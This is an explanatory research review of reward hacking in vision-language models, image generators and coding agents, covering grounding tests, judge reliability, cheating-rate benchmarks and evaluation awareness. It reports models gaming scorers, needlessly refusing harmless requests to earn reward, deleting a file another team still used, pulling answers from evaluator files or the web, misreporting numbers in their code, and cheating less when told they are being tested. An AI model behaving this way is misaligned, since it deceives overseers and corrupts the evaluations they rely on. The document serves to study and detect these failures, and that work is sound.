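Another scoring rule led a model to draw too many boxes. In *VLM-R1* (2025), the model had to find every object on a list that included some objects not in the picture. The scoring code ignored categories absent from the picture, so it did not penalize false detections of them, and the model learned to report everything. Its score on a separate test that counted all categories fell from 14.2 before training to 11.8. With a penalty for extra boxes, training raised the score to 21.1.

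### When the evaluator looks at the picture

An evaluator that sees the images can still misjudge them. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a vision-language model used sequences of images to judge whether a robot had finished an assembly task. It often classified the task as finished too early. The predicted reward rose during training, but the robot never completed the task.

With image generators, the model makes the picture and the evaluator scores it. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, trained the generator Janus-Pro with several kinds of scorer. A scorer that predicted human preferences led to oversaturated colours. An object detector led to simple scenes with the requested object in the middle. Every scorer, and a combination of two of them, also led to distorted pictures, with duplicated limbs, warped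 tennis rackets and, in one case, a human body merging into a bear's head.

The scorers did not prevent this because they barely detected the distortions. Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images, each with one clean and one distorted picture for the same prompt. Counting a tie as half, eight existing scorers rated the clean picture higher in only 39% to 68% of pairs, while guessing would give 50%. The object detector gave both pictures the same score in 143 pairs.

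The team then made a scorer for distortions by refining the instructions to a vision-language model on about 200 example images. It chose correctly in 80% of pairs. Adding it to the human-preference scorer raised the realism score of the generator's pictures from 0.45 to 0.58 on one benchmark, while their aesthetic score fell from 0.61 to 0.55. A scorer that chooses wrongly in a fifth of pairs may still leave a generator many errors to exploit in a longer run.

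Wang and colleagues describe related failures in other media. Some 3D generators produce a figure with several faces because the scorer evaluates 2D views, and each view looks right. Some video generators produce clips in which nothing moves.

### Testing three rewards on models of four sizes

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how hacking depends on the reward and on model size. They trained Qwen3-VL models with 2, 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters, first to imitate good responses and then with reinforcement learning. Most experiments used safety questions about images, where the model should answer harmless requests and refuse risky ones.

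The outcome-only reward depended on whether the request was labeled risky and whether the response contained stock refusal phrases. For a risky request, refusing earned 3 points and answering lost 3. For a harmless request, answering earned 1.5 points and refusing lost 1.5. The only other factors were small adjustments for length and repetition.

The answer-aware reward added $3\sqrt c$ points if the response contained a share $c$ of the words in a reference answer, so a quarter of the words was worth 1.5 points. The evidence-aware reward kept this term and added a bonus for mentioning things on a list of what the image showed. It also penalized words that appeared in neither the list nor the reference.

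A much larger model, Qwen3-VL-235B, acted as the judge of what counted as a hack. Its instructions covered needless refusals, irrelevant or generic answers, and responses that looked safe but didn't help. The Reward Hacking Rate (RHR) is the share of the trained model's responses that the judge put in this category. The Newly Rewarded Failure Rate (NRFR) is the same share among responses that earned a higher training reward than the model's response to the same question before reinforcement learning:

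$$\text{NRFR}=\Pr\big[\text{hack}\ \big|\ r(y_{\text{after}})>r(y_{\text{before}})\big]$$

If 30 of 100 responses are hacks, and the reward rose on 50 of the 100, including 20 of the hacks, then the RHR is 30% and the NRFR is 40%. The reward rose on two thirds of the hacks but on only 43% of the other responses. If training had merely failed to remove hacks that the model already produced, its earlier responses would have been much the same, and there would be little reason for the reward to rise on the hacks in particular. An NRFR above the RHR therefore suggests that training pushed the model towards these failures. Yao and colleagues found this pattern in both the 2B and the 32B model, under the outcome-only and answer-aware rewards.

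The table shows the RHR when training and testing used only clearly harmless or clearly risky requests.

| Model size | Outcome-only | Answer-aware | Evidence-aware, checked by keywords |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 42.6% | 25.5% | 27.7% |
| 4B | 33.2% | 16.6% | 20.0% |
| 8B | 19.1% | 14.5% | 17.2% |
| 32B | 18.3% | 11.9% | 14.1% |

Larger models hacked less under every reward, but size didn't make the outcome-only reward safe. After reinforcement learning with that reward, the judge scored 54.9% of the 32B model's responses as worse than those from before training. With the answer-aware reward, the figure was 26.4%, and the average response improved slightly.

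Most of the 54.9% can't have been hacks, since the judge found hacks in only 18.3% of responses. One possible explanation is the outcome-only reward, which deducted 0.01 points per word and gave no credit for detail. A six-word reply to a harmless request therefore scored almost a full point higher than a hundred-word reply, however useful the longer one was.

Borderline requests made hacking more common. For these, the outcome-only reward gave 2 points for refusing and 0.5 for answering, even though the reference responses answered with a short safety note. The 2B model's RHR rose from 42.6% to 48.1% with this reward and from 25.5% to 30.6% with the answer-aware reward. The researchers added borderline requests to both training and testing, so the increase doesn't show that the model got worse at handling clear requests.

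Yao and colleagues also ran a stress test with a reward that ignored the image and gave 5 points for one exact refusal sentence. Under group relative policy optimization (GRPO), 48% to 53% of responses were hacks, compared with 67% to 68% under a related algorithm, RLOO. The difference makes sense because RLOO doesn't divide advantages by the spread of the rewards. If one attempt in eight gets 5 and the rest get −1, RLOO gives the successful attempt an advantage of 6. GRPO gives it 2.6, and would still give it 2.6 if the reward were 50. But RLOO also reached a high reward sooner, so part of its higher hacking rate may come from having optimized the bad reward further.

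### Keywords against a vision-language judge

The evidence-aware reward was meant to improve grounding, but it led to more hacking than the answer-aware reward at every size. Yao and colleagues attribute this to the keyword check, because a model can name objects from the image without using them in its reasoning. The penalty may also have contributed, since it could subtract up to 1.6 points from a response while the bonus added at most 0.75. The penalty applied even to accurate words missing from the list, so a model that wrote "automobile" where the list had "car" would lose reward for a correct description.

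On chart questions, Yao and colleagues replaced the keyword check with Qwen3-VL-235B, which checked whether the image supported the response. The RHR was 8.5%, down from 10.0% with the answer-aware reward. They conclude that evidence checks help only when the verifier is reliable.

That is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate the verifier, because the keyword check ran on safety questions and the vision-language judge ran on charts. The differences are also small. On 320 safety questions, a gap of 2 to 3 points is 7 to 11 responses, which could be chance at any one size. But the gap goes the same way at all four sizes, which is fairly good evidence that keyword checks don't help and weaker evidence that they do harm.

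### When the ground truth is another model

In all these results, Yao and colleagues used Qwen3-VL-235B to judge which responses were hacks, because people couldn't label thousands of responses from hundreds of checkpoints. They acknowledge that its biases may affect the rates. It comes from the same family as the models it evaluated, so it may misread images in the same ways.

The chart result is affected most, because the judge, Qwen3-VL-235B, also supplied part of the reward during training. The fall from 10.0% to 8.5% might mean that the trained model's answers became better grounded, or that it learned what the judge accepts as grounded. To tell which, the researchers would need labels from people, or at least from a judge that took no part in training. They would also need to try both kinds of check on the same questions.

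The advantage of the answer-aware reward is better supported, but its size is uncertain. That reward favored responses that resembled a reference answer, and the judge was given a reference answer from the same source when checking for hacks. Some of the improvement may therefore be a closer match to the references. The 54.9% figure has a different weakness. The judge's instructions identified which response came from before reinforcement learning and which from after, and this could have shifted all the scores in one direction. It is less likely to explain why the figure was twice as high under the outcome-only reward as under the answer-aware one, since the judge had the same information in both cases.

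Despite its name, NRFR can also count failures that are not new. A model might refuse a harmless request in twenty words before training and in ten words afterwards. The shorter refusal gets a slightly higher reward, so it counts as newly rewarded even though the model already refused before training. Comparing the judge's verdicts on both responses would show how many hacks were new.

One finding depends much less on the judge. When the team trained the 2B model on chart questions and rewarded only the format of its answers, the reward rose to 4.7 times its original level and accuracy to only 1.1 times.

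### Checking what the model can see

Zhang and colleagues train the model without a judge. For each problem, GPT-4.1 prepares a checklist of short questions about the image, such as how many objects of some kind it shows, with answers that a program can check. The model answers the checklist five times. If it gets everything wrong, training skips the main problem. Otherwise, the average share of correct answers sets how strongly the model learns from its attempts at the problem, up to a limit of one half. The model also earns a separate reward for its checklist answers.

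With this method, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 47.9% on six benchmarks, compared with 44.2% after ordinary training on final answers, and it made fewer logic errors and fewer perception errors. Yao and colleagues recommend this kind of gate over a bonus for mentioning keywords.

The gate is easy to pass, though, because the model only has to get the whole checklist right once in five attempts. The model also answers the checklist separately from the main problem, so it could read every number on a chart correctly when asked and still take its final answer from the wording of the question.

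## Can an evaluator test whether an answer depends on the image?

When a task comes with an image, a developer can change the image and see whether the answer changes. Suppose a model names the tallest bar in a chart, and the developer then makes a different bar the tallest. If the model gives the same answer again, it probably wasn't reading the chart. Turpin and colleagues used the same logic when they changed which answer a hint pointed to. The test can expose a shortcut even when the original answer is flawless, and it doesn't require a judge to interpret the model's reasoning. *Mirage Probes* (2026) looks for such shortcuts by comparing answers with and without the image.

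The comparison is informative only if the developer knows what should happen to the right answer.

| Change to the input | What a model that uses the image should do | Main weakness of the test |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the image or blank it out | Do much worse, or point out that the image is missing | The text may be enough to answer |
| Shuffle the frames of a video | Change its answer if the order matters | The order often doesn't matter |
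| Change one relevant fact | Give the new correct answer | Someone has to make the new image and know its answer |
| Add a little noise | Keep its answer | A model that ignores the image also passes |

### Removing the image

*MIRAGE* reports that four leading models of late 2025 kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average when the researchers withheld the images and videos from six benchmarks. GPT-5.1's accuracy fell in most categories when the researchers reworded the prompt to tell it that the image was missing and ask it to guess. Benchmark designers often use this kind of prompt to find questions that don't need the image, so they probably miss some of these questions.

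Blind scores also need a correction for lucky guesses. Ye and colleagues use

$$\rho=\frac{a_{\text{blind}}-c}{a_{\text{image}}-c}$$

where $a_{\text{blind}}$ and $a_{\text{image}}$ are accuracy without and with the image, and $c$ is the accuracy expected from guessing. On BLINK, a benchmark of visual puzzles, a small model scored 49.3% with images and 40.9% without, so it appears to keep 83% of its accuracy. But guessing would score 37.7%, and the corrected figure is only 27%. On the multiple-choice part of MathVerse, a set of illustrated maths problems, the uncorrected figure is similar, at 85%, but the corrected one is 66%. The 70–80% in *MIRAGE* has no such correction, so it overstates how much the models could work out from the text.

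*MIRAGE* also proposes removing every question that any of the tested models can answer correctly without the image. With three models, this removed 77% of a microscopy benchmark, and GPT-5.1's score fell from 61.5% to 15.4%. But the questions had five options, so three models guessing independently would remove about half of them by luck. The new score is also below the 20% expected from random guessing, probably because the filter keeps the questions on which a model's first guess is wrong. The new score is therefore a poor estimate of how well GPT-5.1 can interpret the images.

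A high score without the images shows that a benchmark doesn't require them, but the model may still use them when it has them. The model may also have scored well because it remembers the benchmark. *Thinking with Deltas* gives an example, condensed by another model, in which a trained model listed the same eight bar heights with a blank image as with the real chart. It is very unlikely to have guessed all eight.

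Choosing questions that need the image is only a partial solution. *SeePhys Pro* (2026) found that training without images still raised scores on physics problems that require a diagram. A single problem may be impossible to solve without its diagram, but a model can learn patterns in the wording, formulas and range of answers across a large collection. The gains shrank as the researchers deleted more of the training text.

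### Changing one fact in the picture

A stronger test changes the picture so that the question has a new correct answer. In one of Ye and colleagues' plots, the lowest point is at (−1, −1), and the question asks for its x-coordinate. In the second version the point is at (6, −1), so the answer changes from −1 to 6. The model passes only if it gets both versions right. A model that ignores the picture gives the same answer twice, so it always fails. Other pairs change something irrelevant, so the answer should stay the same.

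This test was very effective on generated plots. When the researchers replaced the test images with grey canvases, the trained model's accuracy at finding and reading the right point fell to zero. Training on grey canvases produced almost none of the improvement that training on the real plots did. With ordinary photographs, someone would have to edit each picture and confirm the new answer.

*Thinking with Deltas* does not need a second answer. During training, it covers random patches of the image and rewards the model when its output probabilities change. It also adds noise to the image and penalizes the model when the probabilities change. A model could meet some of these objectives by making its output almost random, so the researchers added another penalty to prevent that.

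With this method, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 65.2% on six benchmarks, compared with 62.0% after ordinary training. This gain is weak evidence of better grounding, because the paper's blind tests show that models can do well on these benchmarks without images. One model averaged slightly higher without them, at 56.3% compared with 55.8%. Rewarding a change in the output also doesn't ensure that the model has read the image correctly.

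### Shuffling the frames of a video

In *When Does a Video-Language Model Stop Watching?*, Xu (2026) used a perturbation test both to measure a shortcut and to train against it. Xu trained Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to answer questions about videos. At intervals during training, Xu tested the model on a separate set of 640 multiple-choice questions about the order or progression of events. Each question was asked twice, once with the normal video and once with its frames shuffled. The "visual-hacking score" is the share of answers that stayed the same, so a higher score suggests more reliance on shortcuts.

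The training reward was

$$r=0.9a+0.1f-\lambda h$$

Here $a$ is 1 if the answer is correct, and $f$ is 1 if it has the required format. The last term is a penalty of strength $\lambda$ that applies when $h=1$, meaning the answer is correct and stays the same after shuffling.

Suppose a video shows a child picking up a ball and then falling, and the question asks what the child did before falling. A correct answer in the right format earns 1.0 before any penalty. If the model gives the same answer to the shuffled video, the reward drops to 0 at $\lambda=1$ and to −1.0 at $\lambda=2$. If its answer to the shuffled video is different, it keeps the 1.0. A wrong answer to the normal video in the right format earns 0.1 at any penalty strength.

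Without a penalty, the visual-hacking score stayed between about 0.75 and 0.78 until step 16, then rose to about 0.91 by around step 24. A second run with a different random seed followed almost the same curve. The table shows where the score and accuracy settled at each penalty strength. The last column is accuracy minus the column before it.

| Penalty strength | Unchanged after shuffling | Accuracy | Correct and unchanged | Correct but changed |
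|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.17 |

Xu also tested whether timing matters by training saved versions of the unpenalized model for 50 more steps each with a penalty of 1. Starting the penalty before the rise brought the score down to 0.60. Starting it during the rise brought the score to between 0.74 and 0.78, and starting it afterwards left the score between 0.78 and 0.88. Xu concludes that the penalty works best before the shortcut has formed.

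Another run complicates that conclusion. With a penalty of 1 from the first step, the score still climbed to about 0.89 before falling to 0.67. A late penalty might also work if it ran for more than 50 steps.

### Does an unchanged answer mean a shortcut?

The score was already about 0.75 before the rise, so most answers didn't depend on frame order. The original model may have been taking shortcuts, but many questions may also be answerable from single frames. If only one of the five options mentions an object that appears in the video, a careful viewer would choose it whatever the order. Under Xu's score, that choice counts as evidence of a shortcut. Having people answer the questions with shuffled videos would show which questions depend on order, and what score a model that uses the video properly should get.

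The rise is similarly ambiguous. A model that gets better at recognising what is in each frame would become more accurate, and its answers would also change less when the frames are shuffled.

The penalty can also reward mistakes. Let $q$ be the chance that the model gives the same correct answer to the shuffled video. A correct answer to the normal video then earns $1-\lambda q$ on average, while a wrong one earns 0.1. Answering correctly pays better only when

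$$\lambda q<0.9$$

At $\lambda=1$, this fails only for questions where shuffling almost never changes the answer. At $\lambda=2$, it fails whenever $q$ is above 0.45. The stronger penalty therefore gives the model an incentive to give wrong answers to questions it could answer correctly from individual frames.

The results are consistent with this. Between penalties of 0 and 2, correct answers that didn't change with shuffling fell by 40 percentage points, while those that did change rose by only 13, so accuracy fell by 27 points. Xu interprets the lost accuracy as having come from shortcuts. Some of it may have, but the experiment can't separate lost shortcuts from lost ability. Ye and colleagues' paired plots don't have this problem, because the model earns reward for the correct answer to each version.

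Xu describes the work as a detailed case study because it covers one model and one form of penalty. Each penalty strength above zero also had only one full run. The study is reasonable evidence that training can quickly make answers less sensitive to frame order, but not that the same timing or penalty strengths would apply to other models.

### Rewarding the model for seeing correctly

Other methods try to reward perception. *Vision-SR1* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) has the model describe the image before it reasons and answers. The model then receives only the question and its description. If it still reaches the correct answer, the description earns a reward.

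This raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average score on seven benchmarks to 52.2%, compared with 50.7% for a model trained on the same data with a reward for answers only. Li and colleagues also measured how often the model answered correctly despite an inadequate description, meaning one from which Gemini 2.5 Flash could not reach the answer. They report a fall from 10.1% to 9.8%, but the simple average across the seven benchmarks is about 8.7% in both cases, so there is little sign that the method reduced shortcuts in this model. A 3-billion-parameter version improved slightly more.

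The model writes its description after seeing the question, so it could guess the answer without using the image and then describe an image that supports the guess. That description would still earn the reward and pass Gemini's check. *MIRAGE* found that models given no image do something similar, describing one that would imply the answer they chose.

PEARL, the checklist method of Zhang and colleagues, is harder to satisfy in this way because each question about the image has a known answer. It gained 3.7 points over ordinary training. Rewarding the checklist answers added 1.6 points, and changing how training filtered problems and dropping the Kullback–Leibler penalty together added 0.9. The gate added the other 1.2, so halting updates accounts for at most a third of the gain.

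The gate also gives every attempt at a problem the same weight. If the model reads the diagram in one attempt and guesses the same answer from the text in another, training reinforces both attempts equally.

PEARL also helped a newer model, Qwen3-VL-8B, whose average score fell from 62.0% to 61.1% with ordinary training but rose to 63.5% with PEARL. A longer checklist of questions based on detailed image descriptions did worse than the original. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, Vision-SR1 scored 42.1%, below ordinary training. The two papers used different sets of benchmarks, so a small lead in either is weak evidence that one method is generally better.

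An outside object detector could check whether the objects a model mentions are in the picture and where they are. It wouldn't share the model's language habits. But it can identify only the kinds of object it was trained to recognise, and many questions are about relationships or the order of events. Detectors also have other weaknesses. The one Hong and colleagues used to train an image generator usually couldn't tell clean pictures from distorted ones.

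Step-by-step visual checks apply process supervision to images by scoring each claim or crop as well as the final answer. The best evidence for them here comes from Hou and colleagues, who successfully rewarded accurate crops. But *Thinking with Deltas* warns that judges of intermediate steps pass on their own biases. The judge also needs to see the image, because it can't tell an accurate description from an invented one by reading only the text of a step.

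### Can the judge see the image?

Yao and colleagues found that a keyword check on visual evidence did worse than a reward without one, while a vision-language judge did slightly better. That makes the judge's eyesight important. Kumar, Feng and Tang (2026), in *MJ1*, trained a judge to write down what it sees before it scores anything. The judge compares two responses in five steps:

1. It describes the images.
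2. It lists the claims in each response.
3. It checks the claims against its descriptions.
4. It compares the responses on a set of criteria.
5. It gives each response a score from 1 to 10, with no ties.

During training, the researchers rewarded the judge for using the right format, choosing the response labeled as better, and being consistent. To test consistency, they swapped the two responses and the judge's notes on them, then had it repeat the last two steps. The judge received the reward if its preference also switched. Before they added this reward, the judge chose the first response about twice as often as the second.

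The table shows accuracy on the four parts of Multimodal RewardBench 2, a benchmark for judges. Each part has 1,000 pairs of responses. MJ1 started as Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B.

| Part | Before training | MJ1 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated images | 60.0% | 80.2% | 74.4% |
| Edited images | 59.5% | 78.1% | 74.9% |
| Mixed text and images | 57.3% | 73.5% | 76.4% |
| Visual reasoning | 57.3% | 76.4% | 79.5% |
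| Average | 58.5% | 77.0% | 76.3% |

The overall lead over Gemini 3 Pro could be chance, and Gemini did better on visual reasoning, the part closest to checking answers about an image. Still, the gain from training is large for a small judge. It is less clear how much of that gain came from describing the images first. Using the five steps without training raised accuracy by 3.8 points on edited images and 1.7 points on visual reasoning. With 500 pairs in each test, a 1.7-point gain is only eight or nine more correct answers.

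Kumar and colleagues also gave the untrained judge the wrong images or blank ones. Its accuracy fell close to chance, so its decisions depended on the images. This test is useful for any visual judge, but it would be more informative after training, when the judge may have learned shortcuts. The consistency reward alone can't prevent shortcuts, because a judge that always preferred the longer response would still switch its preference correctly whenever the responses swapped places. The researchers acknowledge that a judge could learn to write notes that agree with each other but not with the images.

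Newer models still make basic visual mistakes. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, 58% of which include an image. An AI judge attributed 73% of the wrong answers to errors in visual perception, most often misjudging a position or direction or miscounting objects. A second AI judge put the figure at 72%. *HumanSightBench* (2026) also found consistent weaknesses on 2,876 visual questions that people find easy.

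The 73% is a share of the models' errors, not of all their answers. The five best models answered 96–98% of all the questions correctly on a single try. The researchers also chose questions that at least one earlier model had failed, so the figure doesn't estimate how often perception causes errors in ordinary work. The models were also answering the questions themselves rather than judging other models' answers.

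A more worrying finding for oversight is that extra reasoning helped much less with vision. Kelly and colleagues measured how often a model answered all four versions of a question correctly four times each. More reasoning raised this rate for Gemini 4 Carbon from 55.1% to 97.5% on maths and symbol tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision tasks. If a judge like MJ1 miscounts the objects in its first step, it will check every later claim against the wrong number.

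Second, different models often failed the same questions. In one group of four similar spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same one. A judge from a different company may therefore misread the same picture as the model it is grading.

### Whether a grounding test would survive training

Wong and colleagues found that training a model against text monitors made the monitors less reliable, and a grounding test could fail in a similar way. A shuffled video has abrupt jumps and a blank canvas is easy to recognise, so a model could learn to change its answer whenever it detects either one. Its test score would then improve even if it still relied on shortcuts with normal images.

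To find out, researchers could train models of several sizes on videos that exist in two natural versions, such as two recordings of the same actions in different orders. People would first answer the questions for both versions to confirm which answers should change. One group of models would train with a penalty for unchanged answers, as in Xu's study. A second group would be rewarded for answering correctly on each version, and a third would train on ordinary videos and be rewarded only for correct answers.

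The researchers would reserve some kinds of change, such as replacing an object or reversing a movement, for testing only. They would keep training well past the point where the training score stops improving, because Ye and colleagues found that grounding can decline while benchmark accuracy does not. If the models also improved on the reserved changes and stayed accurate on questions where order doesn't matter, developers could use grounding tests as part of the reward. If only the training score improved, the tests would be more useful as occasional checks that are never used for training.

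## Do low measured cheating rates show that models have stopped exploiting evaluators?

Several of the newest models almost never cheat when researchers give them the chance. Their developers may have trained them not to cheat, or the models may have learned to recognise tests, in which case they might still cheat in ordinary use.

### The newest models score very low

The most encouraging figures come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that Gray Swan launched in December 2026. The company gives agents ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios, calculates the share of runs with cheating in each scenario, and averages the 25 shares. It keeps the tasks private so that they stay out of training data.

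*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) defines cheating to include tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. One agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. The table gives cheating rates for nine of the 20 models.

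| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models with the lowest rates. The drop from Claude Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 suggests that a developer can reduce cheating considerably between versions.

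Some earlier tests found much higher rates of cheating. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI September 2026* (2026), a review by a non-profit research institute, cites a METR report in which Claude Opus 4.6 tried to hack in about 80% of its attempts at one set of coding tasks. It also describes a check by the coding company Cursor, in which an auditing model judged that Claude Opus 4.8 had retrieved a known solution in 63% of its successful bug fixes. Those tasks differ from Gray Swan's, so comparing the figures doesn't measure a decline.

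The low rates are also imprecise. Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5, so the ranking of the best models is uncertain, although the gap between them and Grok 4.7 is far too large to be chance. An average can also hide a reliable hack, since a model that cheated every time in one of the 25 scenarios and never in the others would score 4%.

Twenty-five scenarios may also miss a weakness. If a model cheats on one in twenty kinds of task, a random sample of 25 kinds would include none that it cheats on about 28% of the time. The real chance of missing the weakness is probably higher, because the 25 scenarios share 11 environments.

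### Hacks that a count can miss

A cheating rate includes only the cheating that someone detected. Earlier audits of Cybench, a set of security tasks, found cheating in 0.3% of logs and in 3.4% of successful runs. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports a more thorough audit that individually examined all 1,518 runs of 22 models on 23 tasks under three prompts. With the ordinary prompt, 37.1% of successful runs involved cheating, such as finding a published solution online or reading the answer from the evaluation system's files.

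The 0.3% is a share of all logs, so the comparable figure is cheated passes as a share of all runs. The models passed 41.5% of runs but solved only 26.1% without cheating, so 15.4% of runs were cheated passes. That is still about fifty times the 0.3%. Missed hacks may not explain all of the difference, since the audits did not necessarily cover the same models or test conditions.

Language models also struggle to find hacks in long records. 杨 (2026), in *Meta AI 推出 HackBench 基准*, describes a Meta test in which models had to identify the exact commands that made up a hack. The records averaged 264 commands, and typically only one belonged to the hack. Claude Opus 5 did best, with an F1 score of 65%, and all but one of the others scored below 53%. Deciding whether a record contains a hack should be easier than finding the exact command. Meta inserted 128 of the 169 hacks, so agents' own hacks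 could be easier or harder to find.

An evaluator that misses some hacks would be unlikely to reduce a high cheating rate to a measured 0.8%, though. If it caught only half of all hacks and raised no false alarms, the true rate would be 1.6%. For the true rate to be 20%, it would have to miss 24 of every 25 hacks. The same tests caught Gemini 3.8 Flash cheating in most of its runs, so they can detect at least some kinds of hack. The greater risk is that a newer model uses a kind of hack that the evaluator almost always mistakes for honest work.

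*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) takes a well-known set of coding and command-line tasks and plants hacks in them that a program can detect, so it doesn't rely on a judge. This should make the count of planted hacks much more reliable, but it doesn't count hacks that an agent finds for itself. A planted opportunity may also look suspicious to a model that has learned what such tests are like.

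### One line about being tested

A small experiment with Claude Fable 5.2 suggests that this suspicion can affect behaviour. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a honeypot, a task with a deliberate opportunity to cheat. In some runs, the prompt began with an extra line: "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour."

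| Model | Cheating without the line | Cheating with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The line barely affected Fable 5.1 but cut Fable 5.2's cheating by about four fifths. According to peralice, Fable 5.2 seems to be the first model whose cheating depends on whether someone tells it about the test. Peralice calls the work, which took a couple of days, "very tentative". Because such tests are expensive, peralice tried only the change that had seemed most telling in an earlier study. Peralice also described the model as "very, very paranoid" in the original title, but withdrew that description after a reader's comment.

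The line may also have worked as an instruction. A model that learns someone is measuring its behaviour might conclude that the user cares how it reaches the result. In Kouremetis's study, telling models not to cheat, with increasingly severe warnings, cut their tendency to cheat from 33.0% to 8.5%, a drop of similar size. But the warnings increased cheating in four models, and some cheating moved from web searches to probing the evaluation system. To separate the two explanations, someone could compare peralice's line with one that forbids shortcuts without mentioning a test, and another that mentions a test of something irrelevant, such as speed.

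On peralice's wider benchmark, which is still in development, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30%. Gray Swan found that the two models cheated equally often, so even a comparison between two models can depend heavily on the choice of tasks.

The graders correctly detected a few hacks by Fable 5.2 on this benchmark, but the model looked so honest on most of it that peralice at first blamed bugs in the graders. The model's account of its solutions seemed to support this explanation. A closer look showed that the model had reported slightly different numbers from those in its code, and that the difference changed what the solution did. A reviewer who trusted the model's account would have dismissed correct detections and recorded a lower cheating rate.

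Fable 5.2 also exploited a flawed Terminal-Bench task that wasn't designed as a honeypot. The task was to make a program faster, and Fable 5.2 did an unusual amount of work outside the part that the test timed and tuned the program to the test's particular examples. Peralice concludes from very few tasks that Fable 5.2 misreports its work and exploits weak graders about as often as Opus 5.5, and that the large improvement is limited to opportunities to cheat that are easier to recognise.

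### How often models suspect a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it may be being tested, was already common in this generation of models. The UK AI Security Institute (2026), in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, found that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards.

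Anthropic's own figure is lower because it counts only records in which the model internally treated the situation as a test and this was connected to a choice it made. As cheema explains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed each record from an automated audit, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. Records that scored 6 or more met the definition. These made up 43% of records for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5.

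A model could recognise every test and still give accurate results if it behaved the same way whether or not it thought it was being tested. Anthropic wants Claude to behave this way, which cheema calls evaluation invariance. But cheema complains that Anthropic reports how often the model is aware of being tested and gives little or no estimate of how that awareness changes its behaviour, or even in which direction.

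Recognising a test of ability may make it easier for a model to cheat, while recognising a test of honesty may discourage cheating. In one case that MIRI describes, Claude Opus 4.6 worked out which benchmark it was taking and used the internet to find and decode the answers. Anthropic documented two successful and sixteen failed attempts of this kind.

Some simple arithmetic shows why the size of the effect matters. Let $e$ be the share of test runs in which a model believes it is being tested. If it cheats at rate $c_{\text{test}}$ when it believes this and at rate $c_{\text{real}}$ when it doesn't, the measured rate is

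$$m=e\,c_{\text{test}}+(1-e)\,c_{\text{real}}$$

Suppose peralice's added line made Fable 5.2 certain that it was in a test, so $c_{\text{test}}$ is 7%. Without the line, the measured rate was 34%. If the model never suspected a test in those runs, $c_{\text{real}}$ is also 34%, an improvement on Fable 5.1's 57%. If it suspected a test in 46% of them, $c_{\text{real}}$ is 57%, and there has been no improvement. The experiment can't distinguish between these cases because it didn't measure the model's suspicion when the line was absent.

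The same formula limits what we can conclude from a low measured rate. If Fable 5.2 believed it was being tested in half of Gray Swan's runs, its measured rate of 4.1% would mean that it cheated in at most 8.2% of the others. If it believed this in 96% of runs, it could have cheated in all the others and still had a measured rate of about 4%. That case is extreme, since considering that a run might be a test is much weaker than believing that it is one. The AISI figure also comes from alignment evaluations, which may be easier to recognise as tests than Gray Swan's ordinary tasks.

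### Measuring reward-seeking with opposite beliefs

A model can also choose its behaviour to suit its grader without reasoning about whether it is being tested. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception by AI models, tried to measure this reward-seeking directly in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026). In one example, a user asked a partly trained model for a random odd number, but stray text in the prompt indicated that a grader rewarded even ones. The model reasoned about the grader, ignored the user's request and returned 4.

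Models don't always write down such reasoning, and they may distrust claims in a prompt about a grader. Højmark and colleagues therefore change the model's beliefs by fine-tuning it on synthetic documents, such as news articles and textbooks, that treat an invented fact as true.

Teaching one belief wouldn't be enough. Suppose the documents describe a grader that prefers list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in Python, and the model starts writing more of them. It might want to please the grader, but it might also have concluded that users like list comprehensions, or simply have seen them more often. The researchers therefore train two copies of the model:

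- **One copy** learns that the grader prefers list comprehensions and the developer prefers ordinary loops.
- **The other copy** learns that the grader prefers loops and the developer prefers list comprehensions.

If $f$ is the use of list comprehensions, $\neg f$ is the use of loops, and $G$ and $D$ are the grader and the developer, the measure is

$$\text{grader gap}=\text{rate}_f(G_f,D_{\neg f})-\text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f},D_f)$$

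Each term is how often one copy uses list comprehensions. If the copy whose grader favors them uses them 80% of the time and the other copy uses them 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points. A model that followed the developer's preference instead of the grader's would have a negative gap. A model with only a general tendency to use list comprehensions would use them equally often in both copies, so its gap would be zero.

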